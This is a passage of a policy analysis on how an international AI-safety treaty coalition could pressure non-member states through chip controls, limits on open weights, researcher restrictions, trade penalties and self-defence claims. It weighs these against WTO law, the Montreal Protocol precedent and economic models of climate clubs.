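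A member's cloud company can also own data centres in a state that has not joined. MIRI's draft requires members to declare and monitor large groups of chips "within their jurisdiction", which would not clearly cover those sites. The American rule reaches foreign data centres by controlling the chips in them. According to Morrison Foerster, it covers American chips even inside foreign-made equipment, and it applies again if a data centre later starts serving restricted customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter limits on chip exports. A coalition could attach similar conditions to every chip sale, but it would need all the main supplier states to enforce them.

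### American law in late 2026

The bureau describes its restrictions as applying to overseas data centres. Chips that stay in the United States are not exported, so the rule may still allow a Chinese company to rent them. The Wiley Rein alert likewise concludes that the rule narrows the bureau's old position on cloud computing but does not entirely reverse it.

Congress has considered a broader change, the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind these controls, to cover remote access. The 2018 law does not explicitly mention remote access, as the Office of Senator Dave McCormick (2025) noted when McCormick and Senator Ron Wyden introduced the Senate version. The bureau could then regulate the rental of computing power as well as the shipment of chips.

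The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and the Senate then sent it to its Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. Like the data centre bill, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first. The large House majority suggests that the idea would survive in the next Congress.

An earlier Commerce Department proposal, from January 2024, would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of their foreign customers, including beneficial owners, and to report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalized it when the Biden administration ended a year later.

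A newer, less demanding bill, the Cloud Security Act, would allow cloud companies to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department voluntarily. Two House members introduced it in June 2026, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Voluntary reports could help investigators, but a company that never checks its customers will have little to report. To exclude outsiders, or even just supervise them, a coalition would need rules closer to the 2024 proposal in every member state with a large cloud industry.

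### Nobody can withdraw published weights

A ban on using members' models would put less pressure on outsiders than a ban on renting chips, because outsiders can download good models for free. The strongest open-weight models now come from China, and they are about as good as the best models that companies offered to the public earlier in 2026. An outsider that lost access to American models could switch to these, and China already promotes its open models to partner countries.

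Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would limit new training to 10^24 FLOP, but they counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 whose training had already exceeded that limit, many of them with open weights. They write that it is "not feasible to prevent people from using them". Their draft instead tries to prevent large improvements to existing models. It treats any further training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training, and bans it above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new models.

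Members could enforce that limit on the chips they monitor, but an outsider with its own chips could ignore it. At MIRI's assumed speeds, 16 H100s would reach 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days, and 100 would reach it in about 12 days. A few smuggled servers would be enough to modify an open model beyond what the agreement allows, although the result would also depend on the outsider's data and skill.

Running an open model also takes chips, but sixteen H100s can be enough for a small research group. Together they have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which would fit a model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each (about 1,000 gigabytes). Serving millions of people would take far more hardware, so denying chips to an outsider would still hold back its AI industry, even though it could not keep a determined laboratory from using a capable model.

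The coalition's best chance to limit open weights is before developers publish them, because each new release raises the level of AI that outsiders will be able to keep. If a developer published a model that could do most AI research by itself, the coalition could only try to limit the chips available to run it. Scher and colleagues suggest that, as an early step, Washington and Beijing agree on standards for open models that could help people make biological or other weapons of mass destruction.

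### Researchers who take their knowledge abroad

Members would also promise not to help with prohibited research anywhere. Article VIII of the draft divides sensitive research into work governments must monitor and work they must prohibit. For prohibited research, it bars members from "funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing", providing controlled tools or chips, and arranging collaborations. Prohibited research could include better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to train a model outside monitored data centres, and more efficient AI chips.

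The list is long because a company can spread one project over several countries. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in another to operate chips in a third. Under the draft, each member would have to stop the part of the project that took place on its territory. If the employee lived in a non-signatory state, the members could still stop the company from paying the employee and the data centre from providing the chips.

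MIRI wants these duties to "travel with people and organizations". A researcher who moved to a non-signatory state to continue prohibited work would risk arrest. The treaty would bind only states, so each member would have to pass a law making the work a crime for its citizens even when done abroad. American law already restricts some transfers of knowledge. Companies may need an export licence to share controlled technology with a foreign citizen, even within the United States.

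Such a law would constrain a researcher who wanted to visit family, keep property or attend conferences in member states. If both China and the United States belonged to the coalition, many other countries would probably hand over a suspect to one of them. But members' police could not make an arrest in the non-signatory state, and its government could refuse extradition and offer the researcher citizenship. The law would not apply to local researchers who had never been citizens or residents of a member state.

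Members could try to stop researchers from leaving. MIRI proposes only to discourage those with sensitive knowledge from travelling to "rogue states". The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects everyone's right to leave any country, but allows restrictions that national security requires. A democracy might use that exception to restrict a few people with secret knowledge, but restricting every skilled programmer would be hard to justify.

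The most important AI researchers may be few enough for governments to track. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to the most advanced work. David Luan, then head of an Amazon research laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with an enormous computing budget to develop a state-of-the-art model. The draft would have officials interview researchers and track where they work.

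MIRI would also pay former AI developers to do safer research, so an outsider would have to offer them more. After the Cold War, governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. AI researchers would cost more, since companies already pay the best of them very large sums, but a few hundred salaries would still cost far less than monitoring the world's chips.

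Researchers who emigrated would still need computing power. If they rented it in a member state, inspectors would see the code for any run above 10^22 FLOP and could recognise a method not on the approved list. Many experiments with new algorithms are smaller than that and would not have to be reported. The coalition could find those only by checking each customer's identity and adding up all of that customer's runs.

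## What trade penalties could outsiders face, and are they lawful?

Trade penalties can threaten a country's exports well beyond the AI industry. A government with a small AI industry might accept losing access to the coalition's chips, but it would find it harder to accept its car makers and software companies losing foreign customers. These penalties also raise legal problems, because most countries have promised in world trade agreements not to discriminate between their trading partners.

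### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would check whether each country enforces minimum safety standards for commercial AI. It would certify countries, while national regulators would oversee companies and might license training runs above 10^24 FLOP and data centres with more than 1,000 AI chips. If a small country couldn't afford its own regulator, the organisation would monitor its companies on request.

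Participating countries would pass laws admitting AI products only if every country in the supply chain had a certificate. They could also refuse to export chips, models and other inputs to countries without one.

The supply-chain rule puts pressure on a government through its exporters. Suppose a country earns $1 billion a year from selling AI services abroad and $50 billion from exporting goods whose makers use AI. Extending a ban from the AI services to those goods could raise the exports at risk from $1 billion to $51 billion, and it gives manufacturers such as car makers a reason to lobby for certification.

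Exporters may have an easier way to comply, though. In one version of the rule, importing states would require only that any AI used in developing a product came from a certified country. The car maker could then switch to a model from one of those countries, even if its own government stayed uncertified. The coalition would still gain something, because the uncertified country's AI developers would lose such customers.

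The proposal borrows from aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards and audits countries, and the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar airlines from countries that fall short. An airline's home country is easy to identify, but importers couldn't tell by inspecting a car whether an AI model was used to design it. They would have to rely on records kept by companies in the country under pressure.

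Trager and colleagues also suggest that a country should lose its own certificate if it doesn't enforce the restrictions. Otherwise, each member would prefer to let others bear the cost of penalising an outsider. Under this rule, a member that kept trading with an outsider would become one. They concede that such an agreement would be harder to launch, and that the departure of a few large markets could start a cascade of exits.

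The European Union's AI Act already applies to foreign companies, based on where their AI is sold or used rather than whether their home country has joined an agreement. It covers anyone who sells an AI system or general-purpose model in the EU, and some foreign companies whose systems' output people use there. Foreign developers of general-purpose models must usually appoint a representative in the EU. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of such models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can order a model off the market.

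The Act's requirements apply to the company and its product, whatever laws the company's home country has. A developer that meets them can sell in Europe even if its home country has no AI law. This approach protects Europeans from some foreign products, but it gives foreign governments little reason to regulate AI or sign a treaty.

### Penalties that increase with the danger

Another proposal is a coalition of middle powers, states that could neither win a race to superintelligence nor stop the superpowers by themselves. The United States and China might both be outsiders at first, so weaker states would be pressuring stronger ones. The agreement would take effect only once its members had at least a fifth of the world's economic output and population.

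From then on, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to all non-members and imports of AI services from them. As an outsider crossed stated limits on AI research, members would tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally cut it off from their economies. In extreme cases, they would claim a right to use force in self-defence.

All members would impose each penalty together to spread the retaliation among them. Suppose a superpower is willing to inflict $20 billion of damage on countries that sanction it. A country that acts alone suffers the whole $20 billion, but if twenty act together and the superpower retaliates equally against all of them, each loses $1 billion. Making the penalties automatic also lets an outsider know in advance what penalty a step would bring, and leaves each member's government less room to give in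 to lobbying when a penalty is due.

The superpower could, however, concentrate the entire $20 billion on the most vulnerable member and offer relief if that member left the coalition. One defence of the proposal accepts this objection and suggests very heavy penalties for members that defect. These would discourage members from leaving, but they would also make states more afraid to join. Compensating whichever member the superpower punished seems more promising. The EU took a step towards this kind of collective defence with its 2023 Anti-Coercion Instrument, which lets the whole bloc respond when a foreign government puts economic pressure on one member, as China did in 2021 when it blocked Lithuanian goods in a dispute over Taiwan.

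To act together, members must also agree that an outsider has crossed a limit. They can see an embargo or a new data centre, but their only evidence of research inside a company may be disputed intelligence. A member that wanted to avoid a trade war could say it was not convinced.

The proposal acknowledges that sanctions might fail once a superpower believes superintelligence is close, because that state might accept enormous temporary losses for a chance at permanent dominance. The plan therefore depends on forming the coalition early, while economic pressure can still change a government's mind.

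### MIRI's penalties for dangerous work

Article XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues applies to any state or other actor, "whether a Party or a non-Party", that is trying to build superintelligence or is about to. Members need credible evidence of this before they act. Except in emergencies, they should first try trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans, and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

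If these fail, members may take what the draft calls Protective Actions. They could sabotage an AI project with cyberattacks, seize its chips, or destroy its data centres by military force. Such actions must be necessary and proportionate, and must end once the threat does. Members may not use them as a pretext for changing a government or taking territory. A member that acts must publish a statement explaining its purpose and what would make it stop, and the Executive Council then reviews the action.

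Members would promise not to treat such an action as aggression or retaliate against it, but outsiders would make no such promise. Outsiders would also have no right to use the draft's dispute procedure, which lets one member challenge another and demand clarification within five days. The council could ask an outsider for information, but only members could complain that someone had misused Article XII.

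The main purpose of these penalties is to stop dangerous conduct, whereas import bans and chip denial also apply to peaceful states that simply haven't joined:

| Design | Penalties for staying outside | Penalties for dangerous AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Loss of AI-related trade until certified | None specified beyond loss of certification |
| Middle-power agreement | Export controls and import restrictions on AI services | Tighter controls, sanctions, embargoes and economic isolation, then possibly force |
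| Scher and colleagues, with MIRI's post | Chip denial and import bans on AI services | Sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans, then sabotage or force |

MIRI's proposals blur this distinction in two ways. First, the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. An outsider that repeated DeepSeek-R1's training run for purely commercial reasons would exceed those limits without breaking any promise, but members could treat the run as a threat that might eventually justify force.

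MIRI's post on partial membership recommends sanctions and visa bans against countries that have many advanced chips and resist softer pressure to join. It cites Article XII, but that article requires evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence, and a large stock of chips is at most evidence that a country could try.

The coalition would do better to separate penalties for refusing to sign from penalties for dangerous projects. An outsider that already faces full sanctions for not signing has less to lose by starting a dangerous project. If the worst penalties depend on what it does, it can avoid them without joining.

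### Would world trade rules allow the penalties?

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has 166 members. Under its agreement on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a member that gives one country's products an advantage must give the same advantage to similar products from all other members. The agreement also forbids most bans on imports and exports. The WTO's agreement on services has its own equal-treatment rule.

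A coalition would need an exception to WTO rules if it admitted AI products from signatories but banned similar ones from outsiders, or if it refused to sell chips to outsiders. Trager and colleagues assume that trade law applies to AI, but note that this is debatable because no trade agreement deals with AI specifically. States outside the WTO, such as North Korea, could not rely on its rules.

One set of exceptions lets WTO members restrict trade when necessary to protect human life or health, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as a pretext for protecting their own companies. To decide what is necessary, WTO judges weigh the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it, and how severely the measure restricts trade. They also ask whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think that AI restrictions based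 on international standards would probably pass if they were effective.

Disagreement among experts would not necessarily defeat the legal argument for trade penalties. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on states' legal duties to regulate AI, cites the WTO dispute over France's asbestos ban. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from qualified and respected sources. Warnings about extinction from superintelligence could meet that standard.

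But asbestos injures people who handle it, and a car designed with uncertified AI may be no more dangerous than any other car. Banning the car would reduce the risk from AI mainly by putting pressure on a foreign government. A closer precedent is the American ban on shrimp from countries that did not require nets with escape hatches for sea turtles. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted the ban's aim but rejected how the United States applied it. The United States had demanded nearly the same rules as its own, negotiated seriously with only some of the countries affected, and refused even shrimp caught with the right nets if they came from an uncertified country. The United States changed its procedures, and in 2001 the Appellate Body approved the revised ban.

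Certifying whole countries would have the same weakness if it excluded a careful AI company because of its government's failings. A ban on every non-signatory would be even harder to defend, since a country can have strict AI laws without signing a treaty. A coalition could reduce the legal risk by exempting non-signatories that follow its limits and companies that accept its inspections.

It would also have to show that it was not mainly protecting its own industry. MIRI partly justifies import bans by saying that foreign AI services might otherwise "undercut the profitability of coalition firms". MIRI is worried about companies that save money by neglecting safety, but a lawyer for an outsider would quote that phrase. WTO judges examine motives. In early 2026 a panel rejected an American claim that certain clean-energy tax credits protected public morals, finding that they were "not designed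 or taken" for that purpose, according to South Centre's *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026), an analysis from a research organisation of developing countries.

A WTO case about online gambling gives some idea of how judges might treat a ban on foreign AI services. Antigua and Barbuda challenged American laws that stopped its gambling websites from serving American customers. In 2005 the Appellate Body accepted that the United States could restrict online gambling to protect public morals, but found that it had not shown that the restrictions applied equally to American companies taking bets on horse races. A coalition that had stopped its own dangerous AI development would therefore be in a stronger position than one that restricted only foreigners.

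WTO members could also vote to waive the rules. They did so in 2003 for the Kimberley Process, whose participants certify that rough diamonds have not financed rebel movements and refuse to trade rough diamonds with non-participants. A waiver formally needs the votes of three quarters of the members, or 125 of 166, but members usually insist on consensus. A large coalition might get enough votes, but the outsiders it wanted to penalise would have good reason to object.

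### When can a state claim that its security is at stake?

The GATT has a separate exception for national security, reproduced in the Jean Monnet Program's teaching materials *Security Exceptions* (2025). It lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, provided the action relates to nuclear materials or to trade in arms and military supplies, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". For most AI services, a coalition would have to rely on the last of these conditions.

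Some governments argue that each state decides for itself whether the security exception applies. A WTO panel first ruled on this in 2019, after Ukraine complained about Russian restrictions on goods crossing Russia. *The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), a post on a trade-law blog, quotes the panel's finding that the exception is "not totally 'self-judging'", which means judges can check whether an emergency exists. Russia still won, because the panel found that relations between the two countries had amounted to an emergency since 2014.

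The United States has had less success with the security defence. In December 2022 panels ruled against its tariffs on steel and aluminium in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. The United States had called the tariffs necessary for national security, and the Biden administration rejected the rulings, according to *The 2022 U.S. Steel/Aluminum Tariff Ruling* (2023), a law review article. The same month, another panel rejected the defence for an American rule requiring goods from Hong Kong to be labelled as originating in China. *United States—Origin Marking Requirement*, a note on that case, explains that the rule followed an American finding that Hong Kong was no longer sufficiently autonomous from China. The panel accepted that the concerns about Hong Kong were serious but did not think they amounted to an emergency in international relations.

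These rulings suggest that penalties for staying outside an AI agreement would rarely qualify for the national security exception. A country racing to build superintelligence while others threaten to stop it has plausibly created an emergency, but a peaceful country that declines to sign a treaty has not. Once there is an emergency, governments have more freedom in choosing a response. Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis (2024), in *The National Security Exception at the WTO*, criticise panels for focusing on when a state may act and much less on what it does. A coalition would therefore find it easier to defend a broad embargo against a dangerous project than a modest import ban against a harmless outsider.

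The United States has asked WTO members to adopt an official interpretation that would end this review by judges and let each state decide for itself whether its action falls under the exception. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) reports that the United States, in its paper, called litigation over essential security "futile" because no government would withdraw a measure it considered vital. Under the proposed interpretation, a coalition could describe any penalty as a security measure, and an outsider could describe its retaliation the same way. South Centre warns that the change would create a "zone of immunity for industrial policy" that most developing countries could not use.

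### What happens if a coalition breaks trade law?

A government that loses before a WTO panel can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members. Such an appeal prevents a final decision, so the winning side cannot get permission to retaliate. Kanth (2026) reports in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* that in February 2026 the United States blocked new appointments for the 95th time, rejecting a proposal from 130 countries. The day before, it had appealed the ruling on its tax credits to the same body.

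Even a final ruling may not help a small outsider much. Antigua won its gambling case, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed it to suspend $21 million a year of its obligations to the United States. That was too little to make the United States change its law.

Members of a middle-power coalition might be more exposed. The EU, Japan, Canada, Australia and China all belong to an alternative appeal system that began in 2020. If China challenged the others' trade bans, it could obtain a binding decision. The United States has not joined that system, but it could retaliate without any ruling.

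Retaliation without permission can also be illegal. China imposed tariffs on American goods in response to the US steel and aluminium tariffs, and a WTO panel ruled against China in August 2023, according to CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs*. Panels also found that the original US tariffs broke the rules.

Trade law would be a weak obstacle for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would matter more to countries still deciding whether to join. Many small states rely on trade rules because they can't protect themselves by retaliating, and they may hesitate to join a coalition that ignores those rules.

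### Does self-defence cover an attack on an AI project?

States have considerable freedom to use the milder measures in Article XII. They can generally refuse visas to foreign citizens, and they can stop trading with a country unless a treaty obliges them to continue. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that an American trade embargo against Nicaragua did not breach the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs, although it did breach a treaty between the two countries. Freezing a foreign government's own assets is harder to justify, especially if that government has broken no obligation.

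The UN Charter forbids states to use military force against one another, except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. Article 51 recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues invoke that article and argue that the speed and scale of the threat may require members to act before superintelligence exists. Under the middle-power agreement, members would recognise extremely dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack.

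Some governments and lawyers accept that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent. The traditional test, from a dispute between the United States and Britain over the destruction of the steamer *Caroline* in 1837, requires an overwhelming need that leaves no other choice and no time to deliberate. A large training run would be hard to fit into this test because it might take months, its result would be uncertain, and its owner might not intend to attack anyone. The case for striking first would be much stronger against a government that was about to use a working system against its neighbours.

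Past attacks on nuclear sites are the nearest precedents. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, saying it was keeping Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of the UN Charter. Scher and colleagues cite later examples, including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These cases show that states will use sabotage and force to stop a dangerous technology, but not that the law permits it.

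The draft's members could not settle the legality question among themselves, because outsiders keep their legal rights. Article 103 of the UN Charter also gives Charter obligations priority over those in other treaties. Calling an air strike a Protective Action would not change its legal status. If superintelligence threatened everyone's survival, governments might act anyway, but they could not assume that other states would consider the action lawful.

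The Security Council could provide a much firmer legal basis. Its binding decisions apply to all UN members, including states that reject the AI agreement, and it can authorise sanctions and force. The GATT also has an exception for action members take to fulfil their UN Charter obligations on peace and security, so mandatory UN sanctions would not need to pass the tests that apply to other trade bans.

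A resolution needs nine of the council's fifteen votes and no veto from its five permanent members. A coalition that already included the United States and China would still have to avoid a veto from Russia, Britain or France. The council would be almost useless to a middle-power coalition against the superpowers, since either could veto a resolution aimed at itself.

### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

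The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the usual example of a successful trade ban against outsiders. Members had to stop importing the main controlled chemicals from non-signatories in 1990 and stop exporting those chemicals to them in 1993. From 1993 they also had to stop importing certain products containing the chemicals from non-signatories, including refrigerators and car air conditioners.

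An outsider could keep trading without ever ratifying the protocol if it supplied data showing that it fully complied with the limits on the chemicals, and the members agreed that it did. It also had to apply the trade ban to other outsiders. This exemption is close to what the WTO's judges later wanted from the American shrimp ban. No government ever brought a formal trade complaint against the protocol's ban.

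Members also considered banning products made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as electronic circuits cleaned with a controlled solvent. In 1993 they decided this was not feasible. An inspector can find the chemicals in a refrigerator, but not in a circuit board after the solvent has evaporated. Trager and colleagues' supply-chain rule would face the same problem on a larger scale, because AI can contribute to almost any product.

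Every UN member eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. The economist Scott Barrett gives much of the credit to its trade ban, which protected members' industries from outside competition and made it costly to stay out. South Korea, a large exporter of cars and appliances, had good reason to worry about losing export markets, and it joined in 1992.

Besides the trade ban, countries had a financial incentive to join. China and India refused to join until richer countries agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help pay for substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Because the fund arrived just as the trade restrictions were taking effect, membership figures alone don't show how much each contributed. The order of events suggests that money mattered a great deal to poorer countries, while the trade ban probably mattered more to exporters.

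Chemical companies were also developing substitutes, so an outsider gave up little by changing suppliers. A government that expects superintelligence to bring enormous wealth or military power has much more to gain by staying outside. The precedent is most relevant to countries that mainly want commercial AI, because a coalition can offer them safe models and computing power as a substitute.

### How often do sanctions work?

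The best-known dataset on sanctions comes from Gary Hufbauer and colleagues, whose *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007) covers cases from the First World War onwards. They judged sanctions at least partly successful in 34 percent of cases. The success rate was about 50 percent when the sanctioning states wanted a modest policy change and about 30 percent when they wanted to weaken the target's military power.

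Even these figures may be too high. In 1997, the political scientist Robert Pape examined the 40 cases counted as successes in an earlier edition of the same dataset and accepted only 5. Pape concluded that in many of the others, force had settled the matter or the target had not really given in.

Datasets that include only imposed sanctions miss cases in which a threat was enough. Governments that expect to lose often concede before sanctions begin, which leaves the more stubborn ones in the data. Much of the Montreal Protocol's success may have come from countries that joined before its trade ban could hurt them. A clear threat in an AI agreement could similarly work better than the success rate of imposed sanctions suggests.

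Trager and colleagues read the evidence on treaties more optimistically, citing a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues as evidence that agreements with enforcement provisions linked to trade and finance are the most likely to achieve their aims. But the review's clearest successes were treaties that regulate trade and finance. The review also found that enforcement provisions may improve treaties in other fields, which supports including them in an AI agreement. It did not test whether trade penalties would stop a state from building a strategic technology.

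Sanctions have had different results in North Korea and Iran, the examples in MIRI's post. North Korea continued to build nuclear weapons under severe sanctions. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for relief from most UN sanctions, but that agreement later collapsed. If an AI project could produce superintelligence within a few years, sanctions that took a decade to work would be too slow. They would be more useful for persuading a hesitant country to join early.

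### Stopping AI services at a border

Import bans on AI services are also hard to enforce, because customs officers cannot inspect a conversation between a user and a foreign computer. Trager and colleagues expect export controls will have to develop further to deal with software. Governments can order internet providers to block a website, app stores to remove its app, and banks to refuse payments to the company. Determined users can still reach the service through a server in another country or buy access from an intermediary.

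Sorting AI users by nationality is difficult, as a US attempt to restrict foreign access shows. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*. Anthropic was trying to obey, but a company in a non-signatory state would want to keep its customers, so a coalition would have to enforce an import ban through businesses in its own territory.

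A ban can work as an economic penalty without stopping every user. Banks, hospitals and large manufacturers have auditors and can face heavy fines, so most would avoid a prohibited AI supplier. If a foreign company earned 80 percent of its revenue in member states from such customers, it could lose most of that income even if every private user found a way around the ban.

A ban would be harder to enforce against published model weights, because a company in a member state could run an outsider's model on its own computers and the government would have no foreign service to block. The developer would earn nothing from that copy, so the ban would still reduce its income, but members would keep using the technology they meant to exclude. Customs officials would be even less likely to discover that a foreign manufacturer had used the same model to design an ordinary product.

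## When does joining become cheaper than staying out?

Economists who study why states join treaties have mainly looked at environmental agreements. They find that agreements without penalties tend to attract few members or require little of them. Trade penalties on outsiders can get most of the world to join, but only if the agreement's requirements stay moderate.

### Why voluntary agreements stay small or shallow

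Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, modelled treaties that no outside authority can enforce. Such a treaty lasts only if each member prefers staying in to leaving. Barrett found that when many countries share a resource, these treaties do little better than no treaty.

Suppose, for example, that each unit of pollution a country cuts is worth $1 to every country, and that cutting *x* units costs *x*²/2 dollars. A country acting alone cuts one unit, because cutting more would cost it more than the $1 per unit it gets back. Two countries acting together count the benefit to both, so each cuts two units. Each then gains $4 from the pair's cuts and pays $2, for a net gain of $2. If they split up, each would net only $1.50, so neither has a reason to leave.

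In a group of four, each member cuts four units and nets $8. If one left, the other three would each cut three units. The leaver would gain $9 from their cuts and $1 from its own, which would cost it 50 cents. Its net gain would be $9.50, so it leaves. A group of three just holds together, but no larger group does, however many countries there are.

A treaty can also keep its members by requiring little of them. Nearly every country has joined the 1992 UN climate convention, which doesn't require anyone to cut emissions, and Barrett's *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) calls compliance with it perfect. An AI treaty could attract a similar membership with a statement of principles. A ban on large training runs is much harder to sustain. Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* argues that cooperation is often hardest where it would achieve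 most, because deterring free riders then takes severe penalties, which members may not be willing to impose.

### Nordhaus's climate club

A club is an agreement that makes joining better for a country than staying out, by reserving benefits for members or penalising outsiders. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed one for climate change. Members would keep their domestic price of carbon dioxide at or above an agreed target, through a tax or tradable permits. They would also charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, whether or not making those goods caused much pollution.

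Nordhaus tested the idea in a model of 15 regions, each of which joins if doing so raises its own national income. The model combined four target prices, from $12.50 to $100 a ton, with tariffs from 0 to 10 percent. For each combination, a computer searched for a stable club, meaning one in which no group of regions could do better by joining or leaving together. Some of the results were:

| Target carbon price | Tariff on outsiders | Regions that join, out of 15 |
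|---|---|---|
| Any | None | 0 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 2% or more | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, with changing membership |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, with changing membership |

Nordhaus considers a case in which the other rich countries have formed a club with a $25 carbon price and the United States is deciding whether to join. Without a tariff, joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off, because it would spend $11.6 billion more on cutting emissions and avoid only $3.4 billion more in climate damage. With a 4 percent tariff, staying out would cost it $15.6 billion in trade losses, while joining would bring it $36.7 billion, because it could tax imports from the remaining outsiders. Joining would then leave it $44.1 billion better off than staying out.

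Most of that advantage comes from taxing others, so it shrinks as they join. The incentive to join could still remain. If every other region were already a member and the tariff were only 2 percent, the United States would lose about $10 billion by staying out, slightly more than the $8.2 billion membership would cost it.

Penalties work much less well when the treaty requires more. In the model, the cost of cutting emissions rises with the square of the cut. If the target price and the damage from each ton both quadrupled to $100, the United States would sacrifice about 16 times as much, or some $130 billion a year, while the losses from a tariff would stay the same. Most regions would rather pay the tariff, and over a range of moderate tariffs the $100 target produces a lower average global carbon price than the $50 target.

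A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP resembles the $100 target, at least for countries with large AI companies. Safety standards for commercial AI are closer to the $25 target. A tariff that is enough to get governments to accept such standards could therefore be too weak to get them to accept the ban.

### What happens if outsiders retaliate?

Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not respond with tariffs. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, dropped that assumption. Their model covers 19 countries and regions and 18 industries, using 2014 data. A few founding members commit first, and the other countries then decide whether to follow. Members set trade taxes at the rates that benefit them most, typically around 17 percent, and outsiders retaliate in the same way.

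For each set of founders, they looked for the highest carbon price at which every country would still join:

| Founders | Highest carbon price with universal membership | Cut in global emissions |
|---|---|---|
| EU | $36 | 13.4% |
| EU and United States | $53 | 18.6% |
| EU, United States and China | $89 | 28.0% |

In the model, the best possible worldwide policy would cut emissions by 41 percent, and the largest club achieves about two thirds of that cut. The club survives retaliation, but the choice of founders matters a great deal. If China is added to the founders, the treaty can require a carbon price two thirds higher without losing any members.

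Farrokhi and Lashkaripour also tested border taxes based on the carbon content of imports, which penalize emissions rather than non-membership. These achieved only 3.4 percent of the gain possible under full cooperation, partly because most emissions come from making things that never cross a border. A ban on outsiders' AI services would have a similar limit. It would barely affect a country that developed forbidden AI for its own use, but a tariff on all of that country's exports would still affect it.

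Both models assume that governments calculate their national income correctly and act on the result. Nordhaus concedes that history is full of "wooden-headed actions of countries and their leaders" but does not model them. The models' exact tariff rates are therefore a poor guide for AI agreements, but, as in the models, penalties should work better when the founders are large and worse when the treaty is demanding.

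### A simple joining condition

A simple inequality, offered here only as an illustration, applies the same reasoning to AI. A state joins when

*b* + *sL* > *c* + *h*

The left side is what it gains by joining, including the penalties it avoids. The right side is what it gives up. The values below are invented, in millions of dollars a year:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *b* | Benefit of membership | 50 |
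| *L* | Loss if all the trade open to penalties stopped | 1,000 |
| *s* | Share of that trade that members control | From 0 to 1 |
| *c* | Cost of compliance | 20 |
| *h* | Income from selling what members forbid | 300 |

Joining is worth 50 + 1,000*s* and costs 320, so this state joins once *s* passes 0.27. If *h* were zero, it would join even without a penalty, because the benefits would exceed the cost of compliance.

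The same calculation shows how each kind of pressure works. A wider trade penalty raises *L*. A rival supplier lowers *s*, so competing offers from Washington and Beijing would weaken a coalition. Chip denial mainly lowers *h*, because a country without chips has little forbidden computing to sell. If chip denial cut *h* from 300 to 50, the state would join once members controlled 2 percent of its trade.

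The coalition's growth can raise *h*, however. As other countries close their laboratories, customers for forbidden AI have fewer sellers to choose from, and those sellers can charge more. If *h* rose to 900, the state would stay out until *s* reached 0.87. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour note a similar effect in climate clubs. As the club grows, its members burn less fuel, the world price of energy falls, and staying out becomes more attractive.

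### Tipping and entry thresholds

Each state that joins raises *s* for the states still outside, so one decision to join can cause others. Suppose the remaining states fall into five groups that differ only in *h*, and members control the same share of every state's trade.

| States | Share of trade | *h* ($ million) | Join once *s* passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 30% | – | – |
| Group A | 10% | 300 | 0.27 |
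| Group B | 15% | 400 | 0.37 |
| Group C | 20% | 520 | 0.49 |
| Group D | 15% | 700 | 0.67 |
| Group E | 10% | 1,100 | Never |

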